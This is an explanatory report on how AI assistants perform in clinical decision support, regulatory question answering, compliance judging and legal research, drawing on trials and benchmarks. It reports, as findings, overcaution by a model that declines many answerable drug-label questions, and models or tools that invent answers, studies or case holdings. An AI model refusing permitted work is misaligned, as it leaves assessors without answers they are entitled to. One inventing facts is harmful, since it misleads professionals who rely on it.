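The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the 13% reduction in treatment errors had led to 13% fewer failures, then under its planning assumptions the trial would have had roughly a one-in-nine chance of a significant result. It would have needed more than 120,000 patients to raise that chance to the usual 80%. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that failures fall as fast as errors do.

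Most of the errors probably don't affect how patients feel two weeks later. An unnecessary antibiotic doesn't stop someone recovering from a cold, and missed high blood pressure causes harm over years. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they weren't feeling better.

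Patients' behaviour can reward poor prescribing. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients seem to have wanted a medicine they didn't need.

The ratings may also exaggerate the improvement in care, because the raters saw only the notes. A clinician who asked about allergies might record the answer only after an alert, which would make her note look more careful without changing the patient's care. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when GPT-4.1 rated the notes and 12.7% when doctors did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference could be because the tool's alerts also came from a language model.

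Better notes can't be the whole explanation, though. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with leading her to the sign of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A single case like this barely changes a 2% failure rate, even though it matters enormously to the family.

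### A Nigerian study that checked the notes against the patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used physician examinations and laboratory tests as well as written notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas examined patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. Neither version was used for treatment. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, and later judged both versions without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, and asked academic physicians to review the notes of 59 patients.

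After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. The assessments of the plans were much less consistent.

| Assessment | Plans with an error before feedback | Plans with an error after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, about 450 patients | 64.2% | 63.3% (not significant) |
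| On-site physicians, the 59 selected patients | 93.2% | 89.6% (not significant) |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63.4% | 47.6% |

The researchers picked the 59 cases because the on-site physician had found the first plan especially harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so these error rates don't describe ordinary patients. The academic and on-site physicians disagreed largely over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose plans often changed after feedback. The academic physicians gave more credit for the extra care. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work.

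After the model's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. They also dropped one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug. Health workers added 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infection, and only two of these were positive. Overall, treatment matched patients' test results no better after feedback than before.

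The health workers were also poor at choosing which advice to take. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether each one would bring the plan closer to the on-site physician's. The published counts imply that health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Agreement with the physician is an imperfect standard, since the physicians also failed to order tests for most patients who turned out to have anaemia. But if health workers could recognise good advice, the gap between the two rates should have been wider.

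This study is a reason to be more cautious about the Penda ratings, because people who read the notes saw a large improvement while physicians who had met the patients saw almost none. It doesn't show that AI Consult failed in the same way. The Nigerian health workers had less training for these cases and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. They also weren't making real decisions, and nobody ran a campaign like Penda's.

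### When the physician signs off later

Google has tested a workflow in which the model does more of the work. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted AMIE, a medical conversation system, to interview patients by text without giving them a diagnosis or recommending treatment. A separate component checks every message for such advice before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a case note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up. This is assisted use as long as AMIE gives no diagnosis or treatment advice during the interview. Raters found no individual medical advice in 90% of its conversations and no definite instance of it in the other 10%.

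The researchers tried this with actors in 60 medical scenarios. A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other group. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. Reviewing AMIE's work took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

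The overseeing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. The independent raters judged that editing improved diagnostic quality in only 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. They approved of the physicians' final decisions in just half of the scenarios, and when they disapproved, it was mostly because they thought the notes needed different edits. Some edits had other purposes, such as shortening AMIE's long notes, and the physicians consistently corrected invented details. Still, the sign-off did more to keep a physician accountable than to make the diagnoses more accurate.

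Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tested AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE interviewed 100 adults before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. Each patient then saw a clinician who had already received the transcript.

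Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. This bound applies only to similar patients, since the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. AMIE's list of possibilities included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first choice matched that diagnosis for 56%. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because clinicians could read its list before making their own diagnosis, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Independent physicians rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

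Clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. That did little harm here, because the clinician saw the patient anyway. If a later sign-off were the only check, use would be unassisted whenever the clinician didn't read the transcript. Neither AMIE study tested delayed sign-off with real patients.

### Which arrangement works best?

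No trial seems to have compared all of these arrangements on the same cases, so differences in staff and tasks could explain some of the differences in results. There is better evidence on how each arrangement goes wrong than on how the arrangements compare.

| Arrangement | Evidence | How errors get through |
|---|---|---|
| The professional commits first | Nigerian clinics | The professional accepts bad advice or rejects good advice |
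| The model drafts first | Replies to patients' messages | The professional overlooks errors in a plausible draft |
| The model interrupts only when it suspects an error | Penda | The professional ignores an alert, or the model raises none |
| A physician signs off on the model's interview later | AMIE with actors | The physician can't recover what the model failed to ask |

Professionals who commit to an answer before seeing the model's have an independent answer to compare with it, which should limit automation bias. But answering first saves no time, and the Nigerian results suggest that it helps only people who know enough to weigh the model's advice. In the trial of a customised GPT-4, even doctors showed no obvious gain in accuracy from answering first.

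Having the model draft first can save time if most drafts are good, but it relies on reviewers to spot the errors, and the doctors in the patient-message experiment did that badly.

An interrupting model leaves the work with the professional and requires their attention only occasionally, so it suits busy staff who already do the job reasonably well. However, a lack of warnings is only weak evidence that the work is correct. In the 2025 Penda study, raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the model's final verdict on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its final verdict on treatment was green. A model is also unlikely to flag errors that it would make itself, such as the missing duties in the gas contractor's case.

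Delayed sign-off could save the most professional time, but the physician depends on an interview they didn't conduct. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them, but a physician reading the note later can't tell how the patient would have answered the missing questions.

For a service with competent staff, the interrupting model has the best evidence so far because it is the only one of these arrangements tested in a large randomised trial that measured patients' outcomes. The case for using it rests more on its low cost and lack of detectable harm than on proven benefit.

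### How far does a workflow trial carry over?

The Penda trial tested the model together with its instructions, alert thresholds, software and users, on patients who came in that day, whereas a benchmark tests a model's answers. The trial's results can therefore support letting Penda keep using AI Consult alongside its clinical officers, which no benchmark score could do. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more, so a large increase in failures is unlikely. The trial can't rule out rare serious harm. It also doesn't support removing the clinical officers, even in stages, because they made the final decision in every case.

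Another clinic can't assume the same effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but all 16 belong to one company with regular audits and one record system. A clinic with weaker care would have more errors to catch, but its notes might be too thin for a model to catch them. Richard Riley, another of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's statement that researchers still need to test the tool in richer countries, where standards are already high. A law firm could copy only the design and would need its own evidence that alerts reduce errors.

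A change of model also weakens the evidence. The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better. A more capable model could still make the service worse if it responded to the same instructions with twice as many red alerts and clinicians stopped reading them. Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because replies had become slow, so their 100 patients are two groups of about 50, and the 3/n limit for each version is 6%.

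Repeating a trial of nearly 10,000 patients for every new model would be impractical, but a clinic can test a new version more easily with Penda's silent mode. The new version runs in the background on current visits, and clinicians rate a sample of its alerts and of the cases where it raised none. The clinic switches over only if the new version does at least as well as the old one. After the switch, the left-in-red rate would show whether clinicians still act on the alerts. A new trial would be necessary if the model's role changed, for example if AI Consult began to write prescriptions instead of checking them.

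## How well do current models do regulatory work?

Nobody seems to have run a trial like Penda's in regulatory affairs, so the evidence comes from benchmarks and from reports by authorities and companies on their own use of models. The best assistants now give fully correct answers to about nine in ten questions about a single law. Scores for judging compliance and reading drug labels are harder to interpret, and few of the tests cover the tasks that organisations give models.

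### Why rules are hard to apply

A correct answer about a regulation can become wrong as soon as the law changes. On 27 July 2026, the AI Omnibus amended the EU AI Act, introducing new deadlines and prohibitions. An assistant that relied on the original text could then give outdated answers.

Provisions also depend on one another, and small differences in scope can change the answer. Answering the gas contractor's question requires six provisions. The contractor doesn't need a fundamental rights impact assessment, because the Act exempts critical infrastructure, but a contractor that uses a high-risk system to run a city's emergency-call platform does need one, even though both are private companies providing public services.

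Similar wording can hide a conflict between authorities. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares requirements from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency. For trials in ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, the FDA refers to a "modified Mayo score" of 5–9 and the European agency to a "full Mayo score" of 9–12, which are different scales of disease severity. A company that misses such a difference may have to repeat a study, which can take a year or more.

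Wu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, 101 pairs of requirements and asked whether the two authorities agreed, conflicted, or one of them did not address the point. It classified 84% correctly, compared with 54% for a simple program that looked at shared words, numbers and terms such as "must". But the researchers had already matched the requirements, whereas in practice much of the work is finding the matching rule among thousands of pages, or establishing that there isn't one. The two people who labelled the pairs worked on AI products and had no formal regulatory credentials, although 59 of the pairs came from published expert comparisons.

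Finally, a regulatory answer needs a source. A compliance officer has to be able to trace each claim to a provision, because she can't defend a decision to an inspector by citing the assistant's confidence.

### Specialist assistants against general models

Virgolin and colleagues ran a contest with their 110 questions. They contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to enter assistants built for this kind of work. The entrants saw three example questions but none from the test. The baselines were GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval from the Act, and an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

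As with the gas question, each assistant answered every question in two modes. In the easy mode, the question was asked by itself. In the hard mode, the assistant answered at the end of a scripted conversation, and only its reply to the user's challenge counted.

The overall score combines eight measures: loose and strict correctness of the answer, loose and strict correctness of the references, brevity of the answer, brevity of the references, tone, and speed. For references, the loose measure requires the right article or annex, and the strict one also requires the right paragraph. All figures in the table are percentages and come from the easy mode unless the heading mentions a challenge.

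| Assistant | Fully right | Fully right after challenge | Expected paragraphs cited | Brevity of answer | Brevity of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 67.9 | 52.3 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
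| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| Search model from 2025 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 68.2 |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat every baseline overall. Their easy-mode scores work out to 91.7 and 86.6, compared with 84.2 for GPT-5.5 with retrieval. But the top four assistants are within about one question of each other on strict correctness, and that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in a test of this size.

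Pharos Labs ranks first mostly because its answers are brief. On the four measures of correctness alone, Ansvar AI has a combined score of 94.9, while Pharos Labs and GPT-5.5 with retrieval tie at 93.4. Pharos Labs cited roughly one unexpected provision for every five expected ones, and GPT-5.5 with retrieval nearly one for each, so an officer who looks up every citation would save a lot of time with Pharos Labs. However, Pharos Labs also missed slightly more of the expected articles than the other three leading assistants, probably because its answers are brief.

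Correct references say little about whether the answer is correct. The correlation between the two was only 0.18 across individual responses.

After the objection in the hard mode, the stronger assistants gave fewer fully correct answers and the weaker one gave more. Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI each lost three or four, GPT-5.5 with web search lost about five, and the search model from 2025 gained about six. These are net changes, so they don't show how many right answers an assistant abandoned, and some of the change may be chance. Still, when an assistant is already good, asking it "are you sure?" looks like a poor substitute for checking its answers.

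Three of the five specialist products did no better than a general model with a basic retrieval system, which a competent developer could build quickly. A company considering a specialist assistant should include such a baseline in its own test. The contest can't show what the specialist developers added, because they didn't have to disclose which models they built on.

### Real errors and disputes over wording

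Most answers to the gas contractor's case made a real error by missing part of the contractor's role. The contractor is both a provider and a deployer because it fine-tuned the system and put its own brand on it. In 15 of 16 cases, the assistant omitted at least one of the six expected provisions. Pharos Labs cited only three of them in the easy mode.

The question about logs is less clear. A company already uses a high-risk AI system and wants to use it for something outside its intended purpose. Its lawyers say the new use falls under neither of the annexes that define high-risk systems. The company asks whether it can go ahead and whether it must keep logs, the records the system generates automatically. According to the benchmark, a use that isn't high-risk needs no logs. The answer failed this criterion in 39 of 48 judgments, and Pharos Labs replied that the company must keep logs for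 at least six months.

A lawyer could defend that reply. The Act imposes the six-month minimum on deployers of high-risk systems and classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intended. The company hasn't changed that purpose by finding another use. At worst, the company stores some records it doesn't need, but the contractor could break the law by overlooking a deployer's duties.

The two most-failed questions ask whether certain supporting tools, such as one that removes duplicate records, are high-risk when used in a field listed in Annex III. Most assistants lost the mark over wording, because they wrote "not necessarily" instead of "no". Their wording is arguably more accurate, since the exemption for such tools doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The scripted conversation in the hard mode even mentions this exception. If Pharos Labs made no other mistake on these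 two questions, accepting its wording would raise its strict score from 89.1% to 90.9%.

About half of the ten most-failed questions seem to involve a substantive error or omission. For example, a provider that learns its system poses a risk must both investigate and take corrective action, but several answers made corrective action conditional. On the other questions, answers failed mostly because their wording wasn't decisive or precise enough. The 11% failure rate on the strict test therefore probably overstates the rate of serious legal errors, though it leaves out any false claims that the criteria don't cover.

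### How far do these results carry?

The researchers work for Regenold, a German regulatory affairs company that also paid for the contest. Their main advice, that companies evaluate assistants thoroughly before adopting them, may benefit Regenold. They published the code, so others can test their own systems. The five entrants may not represent the market, since about 45 of those contacted didn't take part. The two lowest-ranked entrants chose to remain anonymous after seeing their results.

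One person wrote the criteria and another reviewed them. The team checked 50 of the marking model's judgments, and a human reviewer agreed with all of them. This shows only that the model applied the criteria as written, not that the criteria state the law correctly. The marking model and two of the baselines were OpenAI models, and marking models sometimes give higher scores to answers from their own developer's models.

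The benchmark covers one regulation, the AI Act, as it stood on 1 May 2026. Testing continued until mid-August, after the AI Omnibus had come into force, so an assistant with up-to-date sources could have lost marks for describing the new law. Regulatory work also usually combines several laws with technical standards and national guidance. High scores are encouraging for a tool that answers questions about the AI Act, but a medical device company would need to test the same tool on device law.

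### Can a model judge whether a system complies?

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a product complies with a rule, which is a different task from answering questions about the rule. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, some of them with deliberate breaches of the AI Act. Three people from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models scored the same excerpts on the same scale.

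Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts. Its agreement with their median score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and its scores were within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, still reached 0.624, but it scored 65 excerpts above the experts' median and only two below. A company that used it to check documents before an audit would often get false reassurance.

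Rank correlation alone would not have shown this leniency. OpenAI's o3 mini ranked the excerpts about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 did, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.78, but scored them 0.74 points too high on average, while Claude scored them 0.15 points too low. Five of the ten models were lenient on average. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" reduced its leniency but made its scores worse on every other measure.

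The experts disagreed too, with a reliability of 0.651 on a similar scale. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six experts account for much of the disagreement, one with unusually low scores and the other with unusually high ones. Gemini's higher figure of 0.863 does not show that it is more reliable than a lawyer, because the statistics differ and a median of three people's scores is a more stable target than one person's. The result shows that a model can approximate a small panel's view when given the relevant article and a short document. A real assessment also involves interviews, code and a long exchange with engineers.

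Expert labels are scarce in this field. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a dataset for sorting AI systems by risk level, still needs validation by legal experts. All ten models that Marino and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published results for models from late 2026.

### Reading drug labels

FDA assessors compare a proposed generic drug with the approved original, whose label is one of their main sources. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with these assessors to build *FDARxBench*, a benchmark of 17,223 questions about 700 labels. A typical question asks how food affects a drug's absorption. A model wrote the questions. Three FDA reviewers judged 50 of them for relevance, and a language model filtered the rest.

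Each question requires information from one or two sections of the label. The table shows the share of correct answers when the model received no documents, the whole label, or only the passages that contain the answer.

| Material supplied | GPT-5.2, one section | GPT-5.2, two sections | Claude Opus, one section | Claude Opus, two sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
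| Whole label | 54.1% | 41.7% | 56.2% | 42.7% |
| Relevant passages only | 81.7% | 80.6% | 79.4% | 72.8% |

At face value, these results suggest that the models are poor at reading a document of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), which would be surprising. GPT-5.2 even did slightly worse on two-section questions with the label than without it. Unnecessary refusals explain part of the poor performance. With the whole label, GPT-5.2 declined to answer 36.6% of the answerable two-section questions, which could account for more than 60% of its failures. Claude Opus declined only 17.4%, but it invented answers to 22.6% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the label, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.2. Invented answers are the more serious error for an assessor who checks the output, because they could end up in a review, whereas an unnecessary refusal wastes a few minutes.

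The marking explains some of the rest. A language model compared each answer with a reference answer written from one or two passages, so a fuller answer that used other parts of the label could be marked wrong. In a check of 19 one-section answers, the marking model passed only two thirds of those that people considered correct. That sample is too small to use for correcting the scores, but it suggests they are too low. Such marking errors would also help explain why Llama-8B, a small downloadable model, scored 50.0% on one-section questions, close to GPT-5.2's 54.1%.

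Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap between the two lower rows mainly to the length of the labels, and scores fell as labels got longer. But longer labels also repeat more facts in more places, which gives the marker more chances to reject a valid answer. The benchmark is better evidence of when models refuse than of how often they would give an FDA assessor a wrong answer.

### Models inside the authorities

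The FDA has given its staff an assistant called Elsa, which helps with reading, writing and summarising. When it launched Elsa in June 2025, the FDA said it was already using the assistant to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to identify priorities for inspection. Elsa grew out of an earlier tool to which the agency had added retrieval to reduce hallucinations, according to PharmaVoice.

Some FDA staff found Elsa, the agency's AI tool, accurate and helpful, while others got wrong answers, according to *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Of six current and former employees who spoke to CNN in July 2025, three had found Elsa useful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said that it invented studies, as Gizmodo reported. Elsa also couldn't access many of the documents that reviewers need to judge a product's safety, according to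 the CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025).

The tool has changed a lot since then. In December 2025, the FDA offered staff optional AI agents for multi-step tasks in product reviews and inspections, with human oversight, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026, and the FDA lists document generation, data analysis and custom agents among its features. Reviewers previously had to bring data to the tool, but it now works directly on the agency's data, which may solve the problem of missing documents.

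Adoption has grown faster than public evidence of accuracy. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a 148% rise in the AI uses that the FDA reported between 2024 and 2025, and reports that the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer has left the programme's future uncertain. The FDA doesn't seem to have published an error rate for Elsa, its AI assistant, and a handful of complaints from 2025 aren't enough to estimate one.

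In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies assess many medical devices before they go on sale. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports on a panel discussion that covered how two of them approach AI. TÜV SÜD uses an internal system, trained on documents from volunteer manufacturers, to check whether files are complete and consistent, find references to standards and search long documents. GMED is working on similar checks but chose to build its online application system first. Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer on the panel, said he knew of at least three national authorities with projects to use AI in monitoring products already on the market.

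### What do organisations delegate?

These accounts suggest a fairly consistent division of work, but they come from official announcements and conference panels, so they show what organisations say they do. A survey might find more variation.

| Task | Model's part | Person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a file is complete and consistent | Flags gaps and mismatches | Decides whether they matter |
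| Searching documents and finding references | Retrieves them | Reads the original |
| Summaries, meeting notes and first drafts | Writes them | Checks and edits |
| Following changes in the rules | Collects and sorts them | Works out what they mean for the product |
| Interpreting a disputed provision | Offers arguments or comparisons | Chooses and defends a reading |
| Approving or certifying a product | Prepares material | Makes the decision |

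Vollebregt used AI to help interpret a phrase in EU device law during a dispute with an authority, by comparing the provision in all 24 official languages. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD insisted that people must base their decisions on the documents themselves and not on a model's summary. Vollebregt expects that the AI systems of manufacturers and notified bodies will come to settle simple matters between themselves and pass the rest to people.

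In November 2026, regulatory-affairs professionals were still defending the present division of work between AI and experts. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona said that specialised tools save time and money but depend on experts who remain in control, according to RAPS's *Experts*, a report by the field's professional society. Another panel thought that AI could gather and process regulatory information but that people still had to interpret it, according to RAPS's *Regulatory intelligence requires critical thinking, actionability to be valuable, experts say*. These speakers have a stake in the answer, since their employers pay them to interpret regulatory information. But the assistants' trouble with the contractor's double role gives their view some support.

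The tasks that organisations delegate most readily are among the least tested. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model passes an incomplete application. As with escalation, staff may never open a file that the model has passed. Similarly, when a model ranks inspection targets, inspectors may not visit a factory that it ranks low. Unless someone also reviews those cases, this part of the work is unassisted use, even though a person makes every formal decision. To measure the risk, an organisation could adapt the planted-error test by removing a required document from complete files and counting how many the model still passes.

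## When does regulatory work need retrieval or fine-tuning?

In the AI Act contest, most specialist assistants did no better than GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval system. A company that wants to adapt a general model for regulatory work can use retrieval, which gives the model relevant texts to read, or fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Retrieval is usually worthwhile, because rules change and answers need sources. Fine-tuning suits fewer situations, and the evidence for it is weaker.

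### How retrieval works and where it fails

A retrieval system first splits the documents into passages. One benchmark divides 40 regulatory documents from the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own rulebooks, into 13,705 passages. Splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions and definitions. If a rule says that every "firm" must report a loss, and a definition forty pages earlier excludes small insurers, a small insurer shown only the rule will wrongly think it must report. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy used in STARA, a research tool for US statutes, which attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each provision before the search begins.

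Next, the system searches the passages. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This works well for rule numbers and defined terms but misses passages that put the same idea in other words. STARA used keyword filters to save computing time, which sometimes removed valid provisions because states word their laws differently.

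Meaning-based search uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This search handles paraphrase, but a similar passage may be legally irrelevant. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the research tool Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Another tool, asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have identified before searching.

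The system then ranks what it found and keeps the top few passages. Many systems combine the keyword and meaning scores, and some add a reranker, a model that reorders the best candidates. A needed passage that ranks eleventh is lost if the system keeps ten. In the AI Act contest, the basic retrieval system supplied five excerpts, but the gas contractor's question needed six provisions, so the excerpts could have covered them all only if one contained two. Ranking by similarity also ignores whether a rule is still in force. Michigan's code contains a benefit formula that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method.

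Finally, the model reads the passages and writes an answer with citations. It can misread the passages. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court ruling on fraudulent loans but stated the opposite of its holding. In another answer, which also cited a real case, it attributed a defendant's statement to the court. For this reason, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must both exist and support the particular claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

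### How well do legal research tools with retrieval work?

In 2024, legal publishers advertised retrieval as nearly eliminating hallucination, with LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions, taking 40 unchanged from existing legal tests and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before testing three commercial tools on them. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. They also compared each answer with the sources the tool had retrieved to identify the likely causes of errors, allowing for more than one cause per error.

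| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers or refusals | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Hallucinations involving poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

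Westlaw's tool often found useful sources and then misinterpreted them, so a stronger model would probably have helped it. Lexis+ AI's errors came more often from the search, which a stronger model would not fix by itself. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so its answers had more chances to contain a false statement.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The tools may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the hallucination rates don't describe ordinary use.

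The study found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any cases flagged as overruled. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of claims without citations.

The products have changed since, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying these results to current versions. It also describes an April 2026 decision by a US appeals court that found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. Demir mentions another federal case, from October, in which someone took propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither case gives an error rate.

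Afane and colleagues provide more recent rates for a harder task. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64%, an earlier basic retrieval system 66% and STARA 83%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes 596 times. It accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws that existed. In a check of 24 answers, 12 changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

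The answer key came from US Department of Labor attorneys, who spend six months on each survey. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real laws that the attorneys had missed. Correcting the key raises STARA's score to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, made a full correction only for that tool. In a sample of three questions, though, only 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw and 3 of 8 from Lexis+ AI were valid, so both tools would probably still score below STARA after a full correction.

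All of these systems use retrieval, so its presence is a poor guide to a product's quality. STARA prepares the legal text more carefully and has a model examine every provision that passes the filter. It takes about 3.3 hours to answer one question for fifty states, while vendors of the commercial tools advertise answers in minutes.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) varied the search method and the model separately, testing two search methods with four models on 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

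| Model | GDPR, keyword search | GDPR, meaning-based search | Civil code, keyword search | Civil code, meaning-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 did better with meaning-based search and GPT-5 with keyword search, so neither method is better in general, and a team that upgrades its model may also need to change its search. These rates are rough, because two measures that should agree in direction did not. A stricter measure, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts, should flag fewer answers than the broader measure, but it flagged 16.6% of GPT-5's civil-code answers with keyword search, twice as many as the broader one. GPT-5's GDPR answers with keyword search contained about 18 claims each,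 and only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported, so a reviewer may well miss the rare bad one.

### A retrieval tool against a reasoning model

Money spent on retrieval could instead buy a better model. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared Vincent AI, a legal assistant with retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) says that 127 law students each did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The tasks included a client email, a legal memo and a contract.

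*Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (LawNext, 2025) describes a working paper in which students did six legal tasks with Vincent, with the reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools raised productivity in five tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. They also improved the quality of the work in four tasks, by 8–15% with Vincent and 10–28% with o1-preview, and o1-preview deepened the legal analysis in three. But the students' work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and only three with Vincent, about as many as without AI.

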